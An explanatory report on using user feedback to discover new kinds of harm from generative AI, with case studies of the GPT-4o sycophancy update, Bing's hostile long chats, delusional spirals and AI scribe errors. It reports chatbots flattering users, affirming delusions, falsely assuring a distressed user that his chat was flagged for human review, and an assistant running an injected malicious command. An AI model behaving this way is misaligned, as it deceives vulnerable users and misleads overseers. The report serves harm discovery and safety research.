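# User feedback on generative AI outputs as a way to discover new kinds of harm

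## What is user feedback on AI outputs, and when is a harm new?

Generative AI systems, such as the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text or images in response to what a person types. User feedback is anything a user says or does that shows the provider how they received an output. It can be a click on a thumbs-down button, a written complaint, or giving up and closing the window. Providers collect it to monitor and improve their products, and it is cheap and plentiful. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with the judgements of trained annotators, who do not encounter outputs while going about their own tasks. Feedback can also reveal a kind of harm that the developer had never listed.

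*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses "risk" for the probability, judged in advance, that something bad will happen, and "harm" for an actual setback to someone's interests, autonomy or life. Before releasing a model, developers work mostly on risk, through checks known collectively as pre-deployment testing. An evaluation is a repeatable test that scores a model's behaviour on a fixed set of cases, such as a few hundred questions about self-harm with a rule for marking the answers. In red-teaming, testers try to make the model produce harmful output, and they can change tactics as they go.

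An evaluation can only score the cases that somebody wrote down, so it can miss "unknown unknowns", the failures that nobody has thought to test for. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that reports from ordinary people are a good way to find these failures.

### Kinds of feedback

The simplest kind of feedback is a one-click rating of an output, usually thumbs up or thumbs down. Suppose someone asks for a summary of a lease, sees that the summary omits the notice period, and taps thumbs down. The provider learns that something probably went wrong, but not what. Positive feedback is no more reliable. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked at praise that users typed in two public collections of chat logs and found that people tended to praise a model for going along with requests it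 should have refused.

A report is a deliberate complaint about an output, with a category, a written description or both. In ChatGPT, a rating can become a report. OpenAI tells users to tap thumbs down, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern". The provider sets the categories. Microsoft's *Types of AI harm*, a guidance page for product designers, suggests options such as "Output wasn't factual", "Unsafe or problematic content" and "Other".

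Free text lets users describe a problem that fits none of the options, such as "it keeps agreeing with my brother that the neighbours are watching him". Somebody then has to interpret what they write, and Microsoft's *Pattern 15C* advises designers to set up a process for doing so. Many forms ask for both a category and a description. Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content* tells unsure users to choose the closest category and then describe the content. An unfamiliar harm can therefore be recorded under a familiar category, and reviewers can recognise it only from the description.

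Microsoft's guidance distinguishes this explicit feedback, which users give on purpose, from implicit feedback, which a system infers from their behavior. A user who rephrases a question probably didn't get what they wanted, but one who abandons a chat may have either given up or found the answer. Liu and colleagues identify four kinds of negative feedback in what people type: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing it out and correcting it, and asking for something that was missing. They labeled 109 conversations by hand and found that, late in the longer ones, more than half of the users' messages contained feedback.

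Software has trouble finding it, though. When Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to search the same conversations, it caught about 36% of the instances. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tried to detect dissatisfaction that users had confirmed. Random guessing would score 17.8% on their measure, and their best models did up to 15 percentage points better, a modest gain. A person delighted with a dangerous answer has no reason to rephrase anything, which is a worse problem for discovering harms than low accuracy.

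People also give feedback in public posts, such as a screenshot on X or a long account on Reddit, which Dai and colleagues treat as informal reports. A post can describe something that built up over weeks, or that happened to a relative who never used the complaint form. But it may lack the full conversation, and it helps only if the provider sees it and takes it seriously.

### A user's report and a classifier's flag

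A flagged output is one that a user or an automated classifier has marked for attention. A classifier is a model that sorts text or images into categories, such as harmful and harmless. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, automated tools scan prompts, uploads and outputs for possible policy violations, while software and trained experts review the reports that people send in.

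A user can object to something that has no name yet, whereas a classifier mostly finds what its developers trained it to find. Classifiers can, however, recognise some harms that were left out of their training. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a classifier that was trained without any examples from four randomly chosen risk topics and still recognised most prompts on those topics as unsafe. The one notable drop was for copyright violations, where accuracy fell to 62.2%.

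Recognising that something is unsafe is easier than recognising that it is new. In *ProGuard* (2025), researchers randomly removed half the categories from each of several taxonomies, then asked models whether a piece of unsafe content belonged to a remaining category or to none. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, both since superseded, tended to choose a remaining category even when none fit. A model trained for the task did much better, but the paper still rates the problem as highly challenging. A provider that relied on such labels might detect a new harm without realising it was new, because it would see only a slightly higher count in an existing category.

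Both experiments also hid categories that people had already thought of, and used examples that someone had judged unsafe. Neither tested the harder case of an output that looks friendly and that nobody has labelled as harmful.

Clio, a system built by the AI company Anthropic, searches chat transcripts without fixed categories. It groups them by similarity and labels the groups afterwards, to find unknown unknowns in how people use Claude. But as Dai and colleagues point out, a collection of all chats differs from a set of chats that somebody found objectionable. The second set also includes information about what people object to.

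*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) repeats a concern from earlier research that the public may lack the vocabulary and knowledge to report the harms they encounter. A person can feel that a conversation went badly wrong without knowing which category to choose on a report form.

### What a harm taxonomy is for

A harm category is a named kind of harm, defined by how it comes about, what it does to people, and where it ends and a neighbouring category begins. A harm taxonomy is an organised list of these categories for use in testing, review and policy. Testers can use it to see what they have not covered, and reviewers in different teams can file the same complaint under the same category.

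The best-known general example is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. It was created because dozens of lists already existed, and Slattery (2026) argues in *The AI risk repository* that this fragmentation hinders a coordinated response. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes two ways of sorting the risks. A causal taxonomy sorts them by whether a human or an AI caused the problem, whether it was caused on purpose, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. A domain taxonomy sorts them by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains, such as "False or misleading information" and "Overreliance and unsafe use".

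The list keeps growing. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) listed just over 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks in December 2025, a few months before the larger count. Much of that growth may not be new harm, since the repository also grows when its curators add a framework. Still, absence from the list on a given day is weak evidence that a harm does not exist.

Whether a harm looks new also depends on how a taxonomy groups harms. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a safety benchmark for Korean cultural risks, criticises lists that sort harms by topic. In one such list, "Economic Harm" and "Fraud" both cover financial damage, while a risk peculiar to AI, such as people treating a chatbot as a person, may have no place. The benchmark instead sorts harms by how they arise.

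### Three degrees of novelty

When someone calls a harm "new", they may mean one of three things.

A user may report a new instance of a harm that is already listed, such as a chatbot inventing a court ruling that no one has seen it invent before. Lists of AI harms have included false information for years, so the right response is probably to add the case to an existing evaluation.

User feedback may describe a new route to a listed harm, through a different mechanism or in a different setting. Rowe and colleagues describe a post about a coding assistant that ran into an installation error. The error message contained a hidden malicious command, which the assistant ran as a fix, giving a hacker access to the user's computer. Break-ins of this sort are old, but it is more recent for an attacker to get in through an assistant that carries out malicious instructions while helping the user.

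A harm can also be new because no existing category covers it. Rowe and colleagues, who built a taxonomy from Reddit posts, propose a category for the grief people feel when a company withdraws or alters a chatbot they had come to treat as a companion. They found no direct equivalent in any expert taxonomy they reviewed. However, the MIT subdomain on overreliance mentions emotional dependence, so a strict reviewer could file the grief there. The argument for a separate category is that the injury comes from the provider's decision to end the relationship, and the MIT definition does not mention such decisions.

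*ATBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), can help tell these apart. It separately labels where the risk in each unsafe episode came from, what form the failure took, and what damage followed. If the damage is already on the list but the source or the form of failure is not, the episode is a new route to a known harm. There is a case for a new category when the damage itself is not listed.

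The degrees don't measure importance. Drug safety, which has dealt with reports from the public for much longer, includes both kinds of discovery. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026) counts as worth checking both a side effect nobody had linked to the medicine and a new aspect of a known side effect, such as greater severity or a different group of patients.

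### A test case: praise for stopping medication

In spring 2025 a Reddit user said they had told ChatGPT they had decided to stop taking their medication, and that it replied, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey." Gerken covered the post for the BBC in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, as OpenAI was withdrawing an update that had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

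The quoted reply is medically dangerous, but it isn't bad medical advice, because it contains no advice and makes no claim about the drug. A fact-checker would find nothing in it to mark wrong, so the MIT subdomain "False or misleading information" is a poor fit. "Exposure to toxic content" fits better than its name suggests, since the definition includes unsafe content that encourages action. "Overreliance and unsafe use" also covers part of the harm, but it emphasizes the user's trust, and the fault here lies in the reply. A fourth subdomain, on AI systems that act against their users' goals, might describe a cause in training. The list therefore includes the effect, arguably more than once, but it leaves out the mechanism, since none of the 24 definitions mentions flattery or excessive agreement.

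Other complaints from the same days help settle whether the first one belongs under medical advice. Gerken describes one user who said the chatbot had praised them for getting angry at someone who asked for directions, and another whom it praised for saving a toaster at the expense of several animals. Neither complaint involves medicine, so a developer who filed the first under medical advice would add warnings about drugs that did not address the other two.

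A reviewer could also reverse the case by telling the chatbot that the user has resumed the medication. A model with wrong information about the drug would discourage this, while a model that flatters users would congratulate the user again.

Measured against the MIT list, at least, this is a new route to a listed harm, unlike bad medical advice. But OpenAI's own documents show that it was not strictly an unknown unknown. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Staff had also been discussing the risk for some time, but no evaluation in the release process tracked it.

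Giving sycophancy its own category would require defining its mechanism, effect and boundary. The mechanism would be a model's tendency to endorse whatever the user says. OpenAI's account describes much of the effect, which includes validating doubts, stirring up anger and encouraging impulsive acts. The boundary is the hardest to define because it has to exclude both factual errors and the ordinary encouragement that people reasonably want.

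### From a report to a change

One Reddit post does not get a category written or a model altered. Between the complaint and the change lie five steps.

1. Capture. The user rates, reports or posts, and the provider records the output together with what the person said about it. For the medication case a useful record would include the whole conversation and the version of the model.
2. Triage. Staff or software decide which reports and flagged outputs to review, in what order, and who should do it. Stopped medication ought to go ahead of a badly formatted table.
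3. Aggregation. Analysts combine many reports to find patterns that no single report shows. Medication, road directions and a toaster look unrelated until somebody notices the praise in all three.
4. Validation. Investigators check whether the pattern is real, whether the system caused it, and whether it amounts to harm.
5. Change. The developer alters the model, a safeguard or an evaluation, or adds a category to the taxonomy.

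Aggregating feedback yields a signal, a pattern that justifies investigation but does not prove a cause. The word has much the same meaning in medicine. The European Medicines Agency's *Signal management* cautions that a signal does not directly mean the medicine caused the event, since an illness or another drug may be responsible.

User reports about AI need the same caution, though for different reasons. VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* quotes a message about stopping medication that reads like a plea from someone in crisis, but a commentary account on X had written it as an example prompt. The example may still be good evidence of how the model behaves, but it does not show that anyone was harmed. Sincere complaints can also mislead. Microsoft's guidance gives the example of users who find images of same-sex couples offensive, and warns that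 acting on such feedback could spread prejudice.

The order and number of steps can vary. The European procedure validates a signal before it sets priorities, and Dai and colleagues describe only three components: individual reports, aggregation, and action that depends on the result. As far as they know, no public mechanism with all three is in mainstream use for AI systems.

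## Which harms have users brought to light?

Companies publish little about the complaints they receive, so outsiders mostly study cases that reached the press or a public forum. Santa Clara University quotes Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, as writing that AI companies are "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". If a user reported a harm privately and the developer quietly fixed it, nobody outside the company would know. The cases below therefore show what users can notice, but not how often a complaint leads to a discovery.

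### Misuse of GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

In June 2020 OpenAI opened its API, a service that lets outside developers build products on its models, starting with the language model GPT-3. Its staff had studied malicious uses of AI since 2018, especially influence operations, which are campaigns that spread disinformation to sway the public. They designed their rules and detection tools mainly around the risks they expected, such as misleading political content and malware. They also limited the length of outputs, because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading texts by hand.

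The misuse they found was more varied. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that staff stopped hundreds of actors, some of whom were producing spam for dubious medical products or role-playing racist fantasies. The company had not anticipated these uses or had not expected so many of them. After a pilot study, it concluded that its limit on output length had little effect on violations, and that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk.

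OpenAI found that academic benchmarks often didn't reflect the misuse it saw in practice, and it built its own classifiers for content such as harassment and self-harm. It also admits that it took longer to deal with some misuse where it had no clear policy. OpenAI's post doesn't date individual discoveries, but it came out 21 months after the API opened.

OpenAI made this discovery after release, though not really through user feedback. It credits its own detection work and doesn't mention reports from users. A rating button would have been close to useless anyway, because someone who asks for a racist story and gets one is satisfied, and the people who receive the medical spam never see OpenAI's interface.

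### Long chats with Bing

Microsoft had tested its Bing search engine's chatbot before letting the public try it. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), red-teaming of the underlying model, GPT-4, began in late summer 2022, and experts later ran many rounds on Bing's own features. Other testers looked for shortcomings without trying to attack the system. Microsoft also used software to simulate users and GPT-4 to label the simulated conversations for harmful content.

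Microsoft opened a limited preview of its Bing chatbot in February 2023. About a week later, it told users in *The new Bing & Edge* that in chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could repeat itself or be provoked into answering in a tone that Microsoft had not designed. Some people had chatted for two hours. The company admitted that it hadn't fully envisioned people using the chatbot for "social entertainment". Fortune (2023) dates this statement to 15 February.

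Users had meanwhile been posting screenshots on Twitter, including one of Bing describing itself as perfect and never wrong. TweakTown's *Microsoft slaps limitations on Bing Chat after AI produces concerning answers* dates the company's first remedy to 17 February, when it limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. Microsoft announced the limits in another post in the series *The new Bing & Edge*, where it said that only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 or more messages.

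A user in India complained about a rude Bing chatbot on Microsoft's community forum on 23 November 2022, twelve weeks before the company's post, although recognition seems to have taken about a week if counted from the preview. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, drew attention to the thread and quoted one of the chatbot's replies: "I do not need or want your feedback." According to Fortune (2023), the chatbot, code-named Sydney, had become rude after the user compared it to a robot called Sofia.

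Microsoft did not comment on the exchange when Fortune asked. It told Futurism that Sydney was an old code name for a feature based on earlier models, and that lessons from testing the feature had informed the new Bing. Perhaps nobody who could act on the complaint read it. The earlier model may also have misbehaved for a different reason, so the thread is better evidence of a missed warning than of one fault that lasted three months.

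In the first week of the Bing preview, 71% of users gave the AI-powered answers a thumbs up, according to Microsoft. An overall figure like that can hide problems that occur in a small number of very long chats. If analysts had sorted the ratings by each answer's position in the conversation, they might have seen approval fall after the fifteenth question. They would still have needed screenshots or written complaints to learn that Bing's replies had become argumentative.

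Microsoft said it believed that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to mirror the user's tone. The company's remedy, a five-exchange limit, doesn't confirm either explanation, because it would prevent long chats from going wrong whatever the cause.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has reported that it ran offline evaluations of the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. These covered such things as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, although staff also checked answers to questions about suicide and health.

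The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users. It compared the new model with the old one using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. People seemed to like the new version.

Some of the experts who chat with each model before release said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the update's good results in evaluations and with users, and decided to release it. It later called that the wrong decision.

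The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides the complaints about medication and toasters, Dai and colleagues found posts in which ChatGPT endorsed flat-earth beliefs and conspiracy theories, and others about worse performance on quantitative tasks. Some users were experimenting, for instance with monologues by unsavoury fictional characters, and a few set out to elicit dangerous replies, which makes their posts a sort of amateur red-teaming.

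By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The first fix came three days after the rollout started, much sooner than in the other cases.

Dai and colleagues credit the public posts, and note that this harm was unusually easy to publicise because it affected all kinds of users and the examples were often funny or infuriating. OpenAI says it was monitoring early usage and user feedback that weekend, but does not say whether posts, ratings or something else was decisive.

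User ratings may have contributed to the problem, because they helped train the April update as well as helping it pass its A/B test. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of response more likely. OpenAI uses several signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

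An invented example shows how this could go wrong. Suppose a frank reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on predicted thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total, the frank reply scores higher overall, 7.7 to 6.3. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.5 to 6.5, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though the individual scores haven't changed.

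OpenAI believes something like this happened, and that the new changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Besides the thumbs data, the update included fresher data and changes to how the model used memory, and the company says only that each change "may have played a part". It describes no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs data. Answers became more balanced after the rollback, which is good evidence that the update caused the flattery, but OpenAI's view that the ratings contributed is still an early assessment.

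OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and would give testers' impressions more weight in the final decision. For some releases, it planned an alpha phase in which volunteers could try a model early and give direct feedback.

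OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It hadn't announced this one because it expected users to notice little difference. Its staff had also been slow to recognize how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and the company said this use would become a more meaningful part of its safety work.

Favourable ratings were part of the case for the launch, so more ratings would not have prevented it. The users who objected had to show the conversation and explain what was wrong with it.

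### Delusional spirals

Flattery that is obvious in a screenshot can be much harder to recognise in a conversation that lasts for weeks. Dai and colleagues describe an analysis of the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT in which posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support appeared to grow substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. An analyst could have spotted this growth almost as it happened. The posts are evidence of a change in how people used ChatGPT, but they can't establish how common that use was or whether the new model caused it.

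Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues found 17 detailed accounts of serious harm in news articles from April to June 2025, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025). Some users believed they were on a messianic mission or had uncovered a hidden truth, some thought the chatbot was a sentient or god-like being, and some had fallen in love with it or become deeply attached to it. In some cases, ordinary practical use had gradually turned into a fixation.

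Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old business owner in Toronto with no psychiatric history, started by discussing thought experiments with ChatGPT. In May 2025 he came to believe that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula and that the technology the world depends on was in imminent danger. He repeatedly asked whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times, according to Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues. The episode lasted about three weeks and included about 300 hours of conversation. Nolan (2025), in Fortune's Chinese edition, reports that another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped Brooks get out of it.

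Brooks then tried to warn OpenAI, starting by telling ChatGPT. It replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review. When he doubted this, it told him that his distress had triggered an automatic flag and that it had added a manual one. A few hours later, it assured him the conversation was marked for human review as a serious incident.

Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission and found that these assurances were made up. OpenAI confirmed to him that ChatGPT can't start a human review and can't see whether automatic flags exist. Another distressed user, who died in April 2025, also thought he could reach the company through the chat. He believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

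Brooks next wrote to OpenAI's support team. He described the delusions and their severe psychological effect on him, and offered the full transcripts. Support sent an automated screening message, then instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and managing what it remembered. He objected that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for the trust and safety or legal team. The next reply was a generic message about hallucination, which encouraged him to press thumbs down on any incorrect or problematic response. He tried a third time, with files of excerpts, and again got no sign that anyone had engaged with the details.

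Brooks was complaining about weeks of replies, but a thumbs-down applies to only one. He also had no reason to press the button while he still believed in the formula. A form with space for a description would have suited him better, but his emails already contained everything he could have written in one, and the failure came after he sent them, at triage.

### What a classifier might have caught

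Adler also checked whether software could have detected the problem before Brooks complained. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released classifiers for studying emotional well-being in ChatGPT conversations, and Adler ran some of them on parts of the transcripts. In one sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement", according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. Futurism reports that more than 90% affirmed the user's uniqueness.

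Adler ran the classifiers months afterwards, and OpenAI had not committed to using them in practice, so these were not warnings that the company ignored at the time. His result suggests that suitable tools already existed. Whether they would work as an alarm also depends on how often they flag ordinary conversations, since a classifier that flagged every friendly chat would give reviewers too many false positives to check.

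In its May 2025 account of the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said that its work on emotional reliance was not yet part of its deployment process. In August 2025 it announced changes, including human review when a user indicates a risk of physical harm, and it later added mental-health evaluations. The August announcement came between two and four months after the articles that Morrin's group reviewed.

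### The Stanford study of chat logs

Newspaper accounts rarely include whole conversations. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues obtained logs from 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The team, based largely at Stanford University, recruited some of them through a survey between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people emotionally harmed by AI. Brooks helped connect the researchers with participants. The study in effect gave users a way to report long conversations outside the product.

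The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The researchers developed 28 labels for what users and chatbots did, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be sentient, and had a Gemini model apply them. In a check of 560 messages, the model's labels matched the majority view of human reviewers 77.9% of the time.

Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. The paper puts the share of sycophantic chatbot messages at more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. In 37.5% of messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation. A chatbot told one user that their idea was the sort that "becomes multibillion-dollar IP".

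The chatbots responded inconsistently to people in crisis. Participants expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, but encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. In response to 82 messages about violence towards others, they discouraged it only 16.7% of the time. The paper's figures for how often the chatbots encouraged violence also conflict, with a third of cases given in most places and 17% in another.

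After messages expressing romantic interest, conversations went on more than twice as long, on average, as they did after other messages. The analysis can't show whether romantic talk keeps people chatting or whether people already absorbed in a chatbot are more likely both to write such messages and to go on chatting. Moore and colleagues describe their results as correlations and call for research that could establish causes.

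The percentages also can't be generalized to all ChatGPT users, since every participant had come forward because they felt harmed, and the researchers excluded logs with no evidence of delusions. They had no official diagnoses or mental health outcomes to compare with the messages. The logs do show that the chatbots sent these replies, some of them to people in danger. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o and 11.8% with its successor, GPT-5. GPT-5 still produced sycophantic and delusional messages, so withdrawing one bad update had evidently not ended the problem.

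Psychiatrists have long known of delusions that involve technology. Moore and colleagues cite work from 1919 on patients who believed in an "influencing machine" with invisible wires. A machine that answers and agrees is newer, so this looks more like a new route to a known harm than an entirely new harm.

The study also gives reason for caution about automatic labels. The Gemini model marked 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, but human reviewers confirmed only 82. It was also poor at recognising when a chatbot misrepresented its abilities, as ChatGPT did in its false promises to Brooks. Its agreement with humans on this label was only 0.08, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

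### Doctors' comments on an AI scribe

Unlike Brooks, doctors at a large American hospital system could describe a problem inside the product itself. They were using an AI scribe, a program that drafts notes from the conversation at a medical appointment, and its app let them comment on each visit's note. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed the comments on one such product, Abridge, from June 2024 to October 2025.

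The 470 doctors used it for 50,123 appointments and left written comments on 467 of them, or 0.93%. Only 55 doctors commented, and one of them wrote 151 of the comments.

The researchers used software to group comments with similar meanings. On the first pass it labelled 148 comments as noise, although many clearly described safety problems. The researchers then removed the groups unrelated to safety, such as plain praise, and regrouped the rest, which separated the types of error more clearly.

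Medication errors were the largest group, with 72 comments, or 18.5% of those the researchers kept. Doctors described misspelled drug names, wrong doses and poor instructions for tapering a medicine. Others reported that the scribe had left out discussions of surgical risks, attributed one person's words to another, or recorded conditions the patient didn't have.

The 18.5% is a share of comments, not the share of notes with medication errors. The other 415 doctors did not comment, but their notes may also have contained errors, since a doctor can correct an error without reporting it. A group of comments about sleep medicine, nearly as large as the medication group, seems to reflect one specialist who commented often. Dai and colleagues call their results signals that safety problems exist, and say that the true frequency and severity of these problems need further study.

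The researchers also examined 428 responses to a separate survey about several scribe products. Some doctors complained of invented diagnoses and examination findings, while others praised the scribes for accurate notes and fewer typing mistakes. The responses support the concern about errors, but they do not show whether patients are worse off than when doctors took their own notes.

Errors in medical notes are not new, but the comments added detail about where scribes failed in real appointments. Most earlier safety studies had tested them on simulated ones. Thumbs-down ratings alone would not have identified a wrong tapering schedule. Dai and colleagues don't date the first report of each problem, so their study can't show how quickly anyone recognised it, and they report no fixes.

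*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) covers about three months of comments on Hyperscribe, another scribe, which works inside an electronic health record. The team linked each of the 107 comments to an investigation and recorded the outcome. Some comments led to a change in the code or the model's instructions. For example, the team changed the instructions so that the scribe would distinguish past medication orders from current ones.

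Other comments were requests for new features, or came from clinicians who expected the product to do something it wasn't designed to do. The team kept a separate category for complex technical problems that needed longer research. The team's example is one patient's data contaminating another's, a problem whose cause it had not yet found.

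## Why does testing before release miss such harms?

A developer can test a model carefully and still release one that harms people. The harm may be too rare to appear in the test sample, or the test prompts may differ from what people type in real use. Nobody may have written a test for it. It may also appear only over many conversations, or later in the user's life. These causes often overlap, but they need different remedies. Running more tests makes a rare harm easier to catch but does very little to reveal a harm that nobody is checking for.

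### Too rare for the sample

A chatbot service might have 100 million conversations a day, of which one in 200,000 harms the user in some particular way. If the developer tests 10,000 conversations before release, the chance that none of them shows this harm is 0.999995 to the power of 10,000, or about 95%, so the test has only about a 5% chance of showing the harm even once. After release, the same rate produces about 500 cases a day.

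Multiplying a test's failure rate by the number of conversations gives a simple estimate of total failures, but the estimate depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares a strict definition, which covers only harmful answers, with broader ones that also count other failures to refuse, and even gibberish.

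A test that finds no cases of a harm still limits how common the harm is likely to be. According to the rule of three, if a harm doesn't occur in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. The bound is the rate p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, p ≈ 3/n when p is small. After 10,000 clean conversations, the bound is about 1 in 3,300, which would allow 30,000 cases a day on the imaginary service. The developer would need 600,000 clean conversations to lower the bound to 1 in 200,000.

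Drug researchers use the same rule, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups of patients. The bound is much looser for a small subgroup. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Anthropic's Clio to analyse 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025 and found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300. A random sample of 10,000 test conversations would include about 33 of these. If all 33 went well, the failure rate among the most vulnerable users could still be as high as 9%.

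The rule also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that testers would recognise the harm. When a drug trial reports no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Suppose testers notice only one harmful conversation in ten. If they find no harm in 10,000 conversations, that gives no tighter a bound on the rate of harm than perfect testers would get from 1,000. If testers don't know what to look for, finding no harm gives no bound.

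Testing can also miss harms that are common enough to show up in it. Sharma and colleagues rated 0.076% of conversations as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. They calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. The rating doesn't prove that anyone was harmed. But at that rate, a random test of 10,000 conversations should contain seven or eight, so a developer who found none should suspect the prompts or the scoring before concluding that it was chance.

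### Forecasting rare behaviour

A model's answers vary, so asking a question once reveals little about rare answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small models 313 harmful requests. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it answered each once, using its most likely wording. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

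In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these small probabilities to predict what would happen after release. For each test query, they estimated the "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's answer would show a given unwanted behaviour. They then extrapolated from the ten highest values to the even higher ones that a larger set of queries would probably contain.

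Suppose, as an invented example, that the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1% (10⁻³) and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 1% (10⁻²). The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 3 to 2. The method assumes that it falls by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. It would be about 1.33 among 10,000 queries, a probability of roughly 5%, and about 0.89 among 100,000, or 13%. A developer who had tested only 1,000 queries could therefore expect the riskiest of 100,000 queries after release to draw out the behaviour about one time in eight.

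Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries did so 72% of the time. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they give developers false confidence.

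Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. None of the simulated releases was more than about a thousand times larger than the test, so the evidence doesn't extend to services with billions of queries.

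The method can't forecast an unwanted behaviour without a rule for deciding whether each answer shows it. Writing that rule is fairly easy when the behaviour is giving instructions to make a poison. But before anyone can write a rule to catch replies that warmly congratulate someone on stopping their medication, somebody has to recognise that such praise is a problem.

Newer methods have the same requirement. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make it less safe, collect the altered model's harmful answers, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to write it. If the altered model is 100 times as likely to write an answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a case. With 500 samples they could estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000, but they still relied on an automated judge of harm. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*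 (2026) addresses probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, save effort by concentrating on unfinished answers that seem likely to lead to the rare event. Both papers start from an event the researcher has chosen.

### Test prompts that differ from real use

Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries contain the same kinds of requests as real queries, in the same proportions. Small differences between the two can matter a lot. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

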